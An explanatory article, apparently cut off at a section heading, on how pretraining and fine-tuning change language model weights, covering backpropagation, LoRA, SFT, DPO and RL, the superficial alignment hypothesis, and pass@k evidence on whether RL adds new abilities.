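# Fine-tuning and pretraining in large language models: which weights change, how far the effects spread, and why small updates shift behaviour

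## How pretraining and fine-tuning change a model's weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already been through pretraining, a much larger first round of training. Nearly every large language model in public use has had both. In pretraining, the model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words of web pages, code and scientific papers. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune the same network on far less data, which can change its behaviour sharply. It may answer as an assistant, decline some requests, and work through a problem before giving a result. Researchers disagree about what happens in this second step, although the underlying mechanics are simple.

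### From text to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), a mathematical introduction to the subject, gives a small example. In the string abcababc, the most common pair is ab. Replacing ab with d gives dcddc, and then replacing dc with e gives ede. On real text, the same procedure turns most common words into single tokens.

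The model swaps each token for a list of numbers, its embedding. For a sense of size, take *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The 7B model in that family (about seven billion weights, leaving out the tables that translate tokens into numbers and back) has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, and each embedding holds 4,096 numbers. Those numbers pass through 36 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the numbers at one position on their own. Neither part replaces what it receives. It computes something and adds the result, so that after layer ℓ the list is

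h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

which is how *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The picture comes from the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of papers on the inner workings of these models, in which layers "read" from the stream and "write" to it by adding. After the last layer one more matrix turns the 4,096 numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Some recent designs complicate the sum: *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes a model with a different way of mixing the stream between layers. For such models the formula is a first approximation.

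Weights are the entries of a model's matrices, and they are the same for every input. Activations are the numbers a layer passes on for a particular input, so they differ between prompts. Training changes the weights directly and the activations indirectly, but the effect on activations can be large. Each layer takes the sum of what came before it as input, so changing a weight in layer 3 of a 36-layer model alters the input to the 33 layers above.

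### One training step, with two weights

Training needs a numerical measure of error. In pretraining, this is the next-token loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69, and a model that spread its probability evenly over the K2-Horizon vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.4.

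Gradient descent lowers the loss by small steps. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases, and the update moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Backpropagation computes the gradients of all the weights in one pass. It starts from the error at the output and works back towards the input, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus.

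A network with two layers of one weight each can illustrate backpropagation and gradient descent. Its output is w2·w1·x, which equals 6 when w1 = 2, w2 = 3 and x = 1. The target is 7, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(6 − 7)² = 0.5. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 6 − 7 = −1. The output rises by w1·x = 2 for each unit of w2, so the gradient for w2 is −1 × 2 = −2. The error reaches w1 through the later layer, which multiplies it by w2, so the gradient for w1 is −1 × 3 × 1 = −3. With a step size of 0.05, w1 moves to 2.15 and w2 to 3.10. The output rises to 2.15 × 3.10 = 6.665, and the loss drops to about 0.056.

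If we freeze w1, meaning we hold it fixed during training, only w2 changes. It again moves to 3.10, but the output reaches only 6.2. More steps would eventually bring w2 to 3.5 and the output to 7, so freezing w1 only slows training in this toy example. In a real network, freezing early layers may also keep the output from reaching its target, because the later layers depend on the output of the frozen ones.

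The gradient for w1 contains w2, so the update to one weight depends on the values that earlier training left in the others. The same training example therefore produces different updates in a pretrained network and a network with random weights. Freezing a layer keeps its weights fixed, but gradients can pass through it. If w2 is frozen and w1 is not, the backward pass must still go through w2 to reach w1, whereas it can stop at w2 if w1 is frozen.

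In a language model, the backward pass starts from a similar difference. For each token in the vocabulary, it is the model's predicted probability minus 1 if that token came next, or minus 0 if it didn't. The error then propagates back through every layer.

Full fine-tuning sends gradients through every layer, just as pretraining does. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the case where "all model parameters undergo gradient updates". The paper mentions training only some layers as a variant, and its example is an earlier experiment on the last two layers of GPT-2. The common mistake of thinking that ordinary fine-tuning changes only the last few layers may well come from image recognition, where practitioners commonly froze the early layers and trained the later ones. This assumption is particularly bad for language models because of the residual stream. Each layer adds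 its output to the stream, so the error at the top can reach the first layer directly through these additions, as well as through the layers in between.

In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, called "experts", and an expert receives gradients only from the tokens that the model routes to it. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, uses about 23 billion of its 375 billion weights on any one token. A gradient that reaches a weight can also be too small to change it noticeably, so one has to measure how many weights differ after fine-tuning.

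### What differs between the stages

Every training stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, repeatedly computes a loss, backpropagates it, and updates the weights. The stages differ in their starting weights, the type and amount of data, the size of each update, which outputs lower the loss, and which weights can change. Pretraining starts from random weights, and each later stage starts from the previous stage's saved weights, called a checkpoint.

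Continued pretraining, which developers now often call mid-training, usually comes next. It keeps the next-token loss but changes the data. The *K2-Horizon* team used about 1.9 trillion tokens with more long documents, reasoning, code and records of software agents at work. Developers tend to count this stage as part of making the base model, though it also fits the broad definition of fine-tuning as any later training from pretrained weights. The stages also overlap in practice. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) included instructions and worked reasoning in mid-training to prepare the model for later training.

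Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example conversations. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but counts only the assistant's tokens. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes Arabic-centred models built on K2-Horizon, excludes the user's turns and tool results from the loss. A quarter of its SFT data is text from K2-Horizon's last mid-training phase, included to protect the abilities the model already had.

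Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), with the loss

−log σ(β·[Δ(better) − Δ(worse)])

where Δ is how much the log-probability of an answer has risen since the stage began, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly a given difference counts. Training therefore pushes the better answer up relative to the worse one, and a frozen copy of the starting model supplies the baseline.

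In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and a program or a second model scores them. A typical update raises the probability of answers that scored above the average for their prompt and lowers that of answers that scored below it. Many recipes also penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved since RL began.

The order SFT, DPO, RL is common, but developers vary it. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their finished versions. Among these, OLMo 2 7B follows the common order, Apertus 1.5 8B puts RL before DPO, and a version of OLMo 3 went straight from the base model to RL. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls SFT followed by RL the standard recipe and then adds on-policy distillation, in which the model writes answers and trains towards the probabilities that teacher models assign to them. The developers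 of the largest K2-Horizon model trained five specialists by RL, merged their weights into one model, and only then ran SFT to fill the gaps they had found.

One small model makes the differences between stages easy to compare. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran the later training of OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI whose pretraining had used 4 trillion tokens. These were the settings:

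| Stage | Starts from | Data | What the loss rewards | Peak step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | pretrained weights | 50 billion tokens | predicting the next token | 0.000074 |
| SFT | end of continued pretraining | 861,812 examples, used twice | predicting the assistant's tokens | 0.00003 |
| DPO | SFT model | 371,767 pairs of answers | better answer over worse | 0.0000025 |
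| RL | DPO model | 29,689 prompts, then 7,499 | high-scoring answers of its own | 0.0000005 |

All four stages in the table use AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent that divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. Under AdamW, the step size roughly sets how far a weight moves per update, whatever the raw gradient. The 150-fold fall in step size from the top of the table to the bottom therefore means that each update moves the weights much less. Larger models show a similar drop. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives an SFT step size that peaks at a tenth of the pretraining peak, and the 7B model in *K2-Horizon* also used a tenth of its pretraining peak for SFT.

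The amounts of data differ even more. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion for SFT and everything after it, a ratio of about 130 to 1. For SmolLM3, a small open model, the figures are 8 trillion and 37.5 billion, more than 200 to 1. Nothing fundamental fixes these ratios, and some developers now use much more data in the later stages. The 7B K2-Horizon model used 250 billion tokens for SFT alone, compared with 21.9 trillion for pretraining.

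Banaei and colleagues tested whether one can detect that a model was trained on a given document, and their results give an early hint of how much later training disturbs the effects of earlier training. They inserted thousands of documents into a model's continued pretraining and compared each with a matched document that they had left out. A single exposure raised the probability of a document's tokens by about 2% on average. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates, at most 21% of the peak effect remained at the end of continued pretraining. After SFT, DPO and RL, 89% of the average effect that had survived continued pretraining was still there. The smaller steps in these later stages probably explain part of the difference, but the effects that lasted to the end of continued pretraining may simply have been the durable ones. The study also used only one small model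 and measured the likelihood of raw text, which may not track how the model behaves in conversation.

### LoRA: training an addition to frozen weights

Full fine-tuning leaves every weight free. The best-known alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that Hu and colleagues introduced. The pretrained matrix W stays frozen, and training learns an addition to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank of the update, r, is the number of independent directions it can use, and developers keep it small. The constant α scales the update. For an input x, A reduces x to r numbers, and B turns them into a change in the layer's output. With r = 8, fine-tuning can change that output along only eight directions.

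Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, and the model starts out exactly as pretraining left it. (A small consequence is that B has to move first. While B is zero the gradient for A is zero as well.)

Each layer of the 7B K2-Horizon model has a 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix, which attention uses to help determine how much each earlier token should contribute. The matrix has 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 update to it needs 4,096 × 8 numbers for B and 8 × 4,096 for A, a total of 65,536, or 0.39% as many. The method is popular mainly because it saves memory and storage.

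LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers, 0.39% as many as W contains, but it generally changes all 16.8 million entries of W, because the product of the two thin matrices is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that is added to W. LoRA does restrict the pattern of these changes, since the entries can only move together in the combinations that eight directions allow. Developers can attach a pair of thin matrices to any weight matrix at any depth, not just in the late layers, and the backward pass runs through frozen layers to reach them. Hu and colleagues note that if r rises to the full rank of W for every matrix in the model, and the few remaining parameters are trained too, the method roughly recovers the freedom of full fine-tuning.

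### Two views of what the update does

The same algorithm could draw out abilities a pretrained model already has or add new ones, and developers describe training in both ways. In one passage, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* presents post-training (SFT and the stages after it) as a way "to elicit" reasoning and agentic abilities, and describes larger RL runs as "extending the model's capabilities".

The *K2-Horizon* team tried to separate new ability from more reliable use of existing ability in an RL run on office-style knowledge work, by drawing 32 answers to every prompt. The share of single answers that succeeded rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and the share of prompts with at least one success among the 32 rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. The team interprets most of the gain as the model succeeding more often at the first attempt on prompts it could already sometimes solve. The rise in prompts solved at least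 once looks like new ability, although 32 failures do not prove that a model could never have solved the problem.

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which the LIMA paper put forward in 2023, is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mainly selects how the model shows them. Another view is that fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, and can add abilities the base model lacked and overwrite ones it had.

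Pretraining and fine-tuning differ in ways that researchers can test experimentally. They can measure how many weights fine-tuning changes and by how much, and what training only the late layers can achieve while the earlier layers stay frozen. They can also investigate why such small updates, sometimes of rank one or two, change behaviour so sharply, and how far the effects of training on one kind of prompt spread to prompts that look nothing like it.

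## The view that fine-tuning brings out what pretraining already taught

If pretraining has already given a model its knowledge and abilities, adapting it should take only a few good examples, a small change to the weights, or even a well-written prompt. If fine-tuning has to build the abilities itself, it should need much more data or larger weight changes, and the amount should grow with the difficulty of the task. Most of the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from researchers testing how little data or weight change is enough to adapt a model.

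### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues named the hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). They wrote that alignment, their term for the training that makes an assistant, teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough for this training, a prediction they could test.

LIMA is the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, fine-tuned on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the pairs came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The prompts varied widely, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants from April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's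 in 43% of cases and DaVinci003's in 65%. OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with reinforcement learning. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples. This comparison is more informative because the commercial assistants had different base models.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,000 examples, none with more than one turn, yet they graded 45.2% of its replies in ten live conversations as excellent. When they added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model, that share rose to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a network how to hold a conversation, so most of that ability probably came from pretraining. On a smaller LLaMA model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't raise the ratings, but more varied prompts and better answers did.

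All of these tests measure how much a person or another model likes an answer to a fairly general question. Such ratings reward tone and layout, so a model that had learned only those would do well. LIMA is therefore a good test of the claim about format but a weak test of anything harder, such as long calculations. Zhou and colleagues also concede that their model is less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response.

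### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the effect of fine-tuning token by token. A fine-tuned model, Llama-2 7B Chat, answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the fine-tuned model had chosen. The two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the chosen token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions.

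The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here", "Remember" and the openings of apologies and refusals. The models mostly agreed on factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dog breeds. They disagreed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

These percentages overstate how alike the two models are, because the base model is always continuing text that the fine-tuned model began. On its own, the base model may repeat the question or make up new ones. A 200-token answer also contains about 15 tokens from outside the base model's top three predictions, and just one of them, such as "cannot" near the beginning, can turn the answer into a refusal.

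A defender of the hypothesis can reply that this supports it, because a base model that answers well once it is given a few opening words could already do the rest. Lin and colleagues tested this with a prompt called URIAL, which describes a helpful assistant and gives three sample answers in the right style. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and changes no weights. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, against 4.44 for the developer's own fine-tuned version. For Llama-2 70B the figures were 4.74 and 4.67. With the prompt, the weaker Llama-2 7B base model rose from 2.90 to 4.33, still below its fine-tuned version at 4.47.

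URIAL's results are more direct evidence than LIMA's because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The base model could already do everything it did with URIAL, given the right thousand-token prompt. But the ratings have the same bias towards style, and Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning.

### Putting the hypothesis into bits

The original wording of the hypothesis is vague, so whether it holds for mathematics depends on how it is read. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took it to imply that a few examples should be enough to get all the benefit of fine-tuning on a task, and found that on many tasks they aren't. A defender could say that a base model may have an ability and still need a lot of training to show it in full. This disagreement seems hard to settle without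 a way to measure "a lot".

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, proposes the bit as the unit. A task here is a set of inputs, such as school maths problems, with a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of task T at score δ is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the score:

C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

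A program that solved 90% of school maths problems with no outside help would have to process English, plan the steps and calculate, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional version lets the program read a trained model's weights, θ, free of charge:

C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, the first length is large and the second is small. The difference between them is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

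The earlier findings give different ways to write a short program. The program can contain a prompt and put it before every question, as URIAL does. It can contain a few training examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them before it answers, as LIMA does. Or it can contain a finished weight update, such as a LoRA adapter, and add it to the model.

Text takes little space to store in such a program because the model can decompress it. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.5 takes one bit and a token at 0.25 takes two, so examples that the model can nearly predict need few bits. Weights take more space. The study uses 16 bits for each trained number in ordinary LoRA, so a rank-8 update to a single query matrix in the 7B K2-Horizon model would take 131 kilobytes. However, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that training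 only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Ten thousand 16-bit numbers take 20 kilobytes.

A list of examples can stand in for billions of changed weights. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on a training procedure. Bob has the questions, and Alice has both the questions and the answers. She compresses the first answer with the shared model and sends it to Bob. They both train their copies on it, then Alice uses the updated model to compress the second answer, and they repeat this for the remaining answers. At the end Bob has exactly Alice's fine-tuned model, although she sent him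 only compressed answers.

### What a few hundred bytes can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried all of these methods on three open models (SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B). They tested school maths problems (GSM8K), English to French translation, and the ability to follow rules such as writing only in lowercase (IFEval). For each model and task, they varied the number of examples, the adapters and the training settings, and kept the programs that no other program beat on both length and score. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of middle length, and adapters among the longest.

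| Task | Model | Score without adaptation | Program length | Score with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French (BLEU, overlap with reference translations) | Olmo3 7B | 22.63 | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 |
| School maths | Olmo3 32B | at most 29.6% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| School maths | Olmo3 32B | at most 29.6% | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |

The program lengths include the Python script but not the standard software libraries it calls. The scripts for prompting with examples take up about 3,700 bits. If the 4,358-bit program is a prompting one, as its length suggests, then the compressed prompt takes up only about 80 bytes. For instruction following, all three models needed longer programs, reaching their best scores at slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. That is still tiny compared with the roughly 24 terabytes of text in Olmo3's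 pretraining.

Donoway and colleagues offer an explanation for jumps of this kind. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". Suppose a model finds eight interpretations of such a question equally plausible, and one example fits only one of them. The example provides the three bits of information needed to pick one interpretation out of eight, but doesn't teach the model to add. They also point out that a model learns a fixed answer format quickly and gains new ability more slowly. Part of the jump from below 30% to 72% is therefore probably Olmo3 learning what form of answer counts. The hypothesis predicts this, but if it happened, the starting score understated the model's ability at maths.

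Their own measure, excess description length, is the number of bits Alice needs to send the answers, minus the number she would need to send as many new answers using the finished model. If sending 100 answers takes 150 bits, and the finished model needs half a bit for each new one, the model has absorbed 150 − 50 = 100 bits of reusable information. With random labels the result is about zero, because nothing in them carries over to new examples. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, applied the measure to tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. It reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and in many cases only a few bits from a single example. This is good support for the hypothesis where the ability already exists. But the comparison only makes sense if fine-tuning can also teach new abilities,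 so the paper doesn't support the stronger claim that it never does.

### Problems with the measurements

No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs and reported the shortest they found. All their figures are therefore upper bounds. A working 545-byte program still fits the hypothesis, because the true minimum can't be higher. Their finding that a pretrained model needs megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best score is less secure, since they may have missed a shorter program.

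The gigabyte figure looks especially loose. On school maths, the pretrained SmolLM3 reaches its plateau only at about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly what the model's three billion weights take up at 16 bits each, so the "program" at that point is almost certainly a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The paper puts the size of the maths dataset at 3 × 10⁷ bits, less than 4 megabytes. Alice could send Bob the data instead. A program that stored the data and repeated the same training run should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. (The study did try programs that train on the full dataset, and evidently none quite matched the copy. It used somewhat different step sizes for the two methods, which may be why.)

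The lengths also leave out the search for the program. To find a good maths adapter, the team trained on 395,000 examples, but only the adapter counts towards the length. This is the right way to measure how much information reaches the model, because anything learned in the search has to fit into the program. But a short program can take a lot of data and effort to find, whereas many readers would take "superficial" to mean that little of either was needed.

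Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to set a threshold for what counts as a short program, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score. In their version, the hypothesis is that "many" tasks have "relatively" short programs. It is hard to imagine a result that would refute this, because a task that needed a long program would not count as one of the many. They also can't measure how long a program would have to be if it couldn't use a model, so the claim that these tasks are complex to begin with rests on plausibility.

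They do have a good answer to the critics who found that performance keeps rising with more fine-tuning data. The definition includes a target score, and the last few points on a task may take far more information than the first seventy. Their results fit this, since programs longer than 151 kilobytes hardly improved on 78.4% for Olmo3 32B. A few examples can raise the score a lot even when reaching the maximum takes a great many. They similarly answer critics who count knowledge as superficial only if training the output layer alone can bring it out, by pointing out that the hypothesis doesn't require the shortest program to work that way.

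### Is shortening the program a small change?

The study also compared checkpoints from different points in training. With random weights, no program got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on school maths. With pretrained weights, the best maths score was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes), and the best score on instruction following took 25 million bits (about 3 megabytes). After post-training, anything beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference, a 500-fold reduction for maths and 2,500-fold for instruction following. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training resurfacing earlier learning, in the sense that it makes it easy to reach the strong performance that pretraining made possible.

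Post-training makes a small change when measured in information. If a 625-kilobyte program can take the pretrained Olmo3 7B to 67.6%, then post-training shortens the program needed to reach that score by at most 625 kilobytes. The change is still large for someone using the model, who can type a kilobyte of instructions into a chat window but not a 3-megabyte weight update.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. They call it elicitation when training makes behaviours in that set more reliable, and creation when training enlarges the set. Whether training counts as elicitation or creation therefore depends on the budget. Olmo3's maths was accessible all along to a developer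 who can fine-tune, but some of it wasn't accessible to a user who can only write prompts, so for that user post-training looks more like creation.

The checkpoint comparison has two further weaknesses. Post-training for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which the paper acknowledges could explain part of the drop in length. The pretrained checkpoints also appear to come from the end of the first training stage, before mid-training, which for SmolLM3 used another 3.2 trillion tokens. If so, some of the effect that the paper attributes to post-training comes from mid-training.

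This matters for the result that fits the hypothesis least well. No program that the team tried, including one that replaced every weight, took the pretrained SmolLM3 past 58.4% on school maths, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%. Later training must have supplied something that the team's own fine-tuning did not. If it came from mid-training, the hypothesis still largely holds, but if it came from post-training, "surfacing" poorly describes at least some of what happened.

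Scores can't show whether an ability was sitting unused inside the base model, but activations can give some indication. Jochen Laubrock, in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether statements were true, including statements with a "not" in them. He also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the truth off a model's activations. The probes did so almost perfectly in every model, even though several base models answered the negated statements badly. Post-training repaired those answers. In these cases the base model seems to have had the information and failed to use it, much as the hypothesis would have it. (A probe is itself trained, so its success shows that the information is there to be found, which is a bit less than showing that the model has the ability.)

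Post-training can also make a model worse at using what it represents. When Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the probes again did well, but on average the models' answers separated the two kinds of text less well after post-training than before. He considers the results for how the models represent the text largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis. He doesn't accept that post-training changes only the final stages of processing, because in the two models whose intermediate checkpoints he could compare, the weights responsible for the worse authorship judgments were in the early layers.

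## The view that fine-tuning adds new abilities and overwrites old ones

On the rival view, fine-tuning should be able to add new abilities because it uses the same algorithm that trained the network to use French and do arithmetic in pretraining. It should also damage some old abilities, because it changes weights they depend on. If this view is right, scores should keep rising as developers add fine-tuning data, and a fine-tuned model should sometimes solve problems or recall facts that its base model could not. It should also get worse at something else.

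### Scores that keep rising

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 where the dataset was large enough. The tasks were school maths, coding, instruction following and "multihop" questions, which need two facts in a row (which woman played Corliss Archer in a certain film, and what government post did she hold?). On every task the score rose roughly as a power law:

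P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is accuracy, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so this growth must eventually stop, but the curve fitted well over the range tested.

They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 examples from the task being tested. On school maths, the LIMA version got 14.7% of questions right and the maths version 46.5%. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA version's answer on 84.4% of the questions and the maths version's on 0.24%. Its bias towards style hid a threefold difference in correct answers, and the same bias affects the ratings behind LIMA and URIAL.

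The team then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, while reasoning mistakes kept falling all the way to the full training set. That fall doesn't necessarily show new ability, because a base model that can already reason, but unreliably, would produce the same curve. The team partly concedes this by adding that models may "learn to apply it effectively". Whichever base model started ahead on a task also stayed ahead as the training data grew.

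Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the Olmo models, accepts most of the elicitation view but rejects the word "superficial". In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, March 2025), he discusses a maths dataset on which models kept improving up to 14.3 million examples, with most of the gain coming early. RL on a few thousand prompts then produced much better results. The comparison slightly favours RL, since the model writes many answers to each prompt and learns from all of them. Lambert concludes that developers can teach new skills but drawing out old ones is far more efficient, and that the hard part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

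### When is an ability new?

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model could in principle write out any correct solution by luck. Asking whether the base model could have produced a behaviour at all therefore can't, taken literally, show whether fine-tuning added an ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts, and counts RL as expanding the boundary only if the trained model solves a problem that the base model can't solve at any number of attempts. This definition is precise, but no finite experiment could show that RL had met it.

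Li and Liu, whose "accessible support" is the set of behaviours a model can practically produce on a limited budget, use some simple mathematics to show how easily one can mistake elicitation for creation. Many RL recipes maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible answer distribution under that objective is

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

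where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability for answer y, R(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Training of this kind multiplies what was already there. Suppose the starting model gets a problem right once in 1,000 attempts, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 0.2, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148, and the success rate rises to 13%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the success rate is 96%. A user would see a model go from hopeless to reliable, although the right answer was in the starting distribution all along.

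The formula does not describe how training finds the right answer. If a solution takes ten steps and the starting model gets each one right 10% of the time, a full solution turns up about once in ten billion attempts, so in practice the model never gets a reward. Li and Liu call this a barrier. They argue that crossing one takes something beyond reward, such as search that keeps promising partial solutions, credit for intermediate steps, tools, or new information. They also warn against treating SFT as elicitation and RL as creation. SFT on solutions from a stronger model can add behaviour that the student would almost never have produced, while RL held close to its starting point may only reweight behaviour the model already produces.

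The position paper contains no experiments, but it implies one, which is to sample the starting model many times and check whether the supposedly new behaviour appears.

### Giving the base model more attempts

The usual measure for this is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

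pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. Two models can therefore rank differently on the two measures. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 2%. RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but the average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the RL model no longer generates the solutions that used to work on the second problem.

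Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models in 2025 and argued that RL mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach. Newer findings on ordinary RL are mostly consistent with this. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models by RL on maths problems, without SFT first, and tested them on 120 problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students.

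| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after RL | 28.3% | 50.1% | 60.6% | 66.8% |

RL models' large lead over base models at one attempt disappears by 256 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, and got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training added what the paper calls a modest genuine gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger effect from formatting. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the RL model solved 19. The RL model solved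 none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve, and the team cancelled a planned longer run because of these results.

All of these numbers may include lucky guesses, because Zhang and colleagues graded only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 23% of the problems right within 256 attempts. Some of the base model's late catching up is probably luck, since guessing helps more when answers are more varied, and the base model gave 9.4 different answers per 16 attempts, against 8.0 after RL. How much of the catching up this explains is unclear, but pass@256 on such a test is a generous measure of what a base model can do.

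Zhang and colleagues also found a sign that the RL model's pass@256 understates what it learned. They built a hybrid that generated answers with the base model but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Only about 4% of the hybrid's tokens came from the RL model, yet it recovered 90.5% of RL's gain at one attempt. At 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, six percentage points more than the RL model alone. Its lead over the base model was about as large, but could be due to chance. RL seems to have improved some of this model's decisions while narrowing the range of things it tries, and over many attempts the narrowing hides the improvement. As the researchers say, this doesn't show that RL created solutions the base model couldn't reach.

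### Problems the base model never solved

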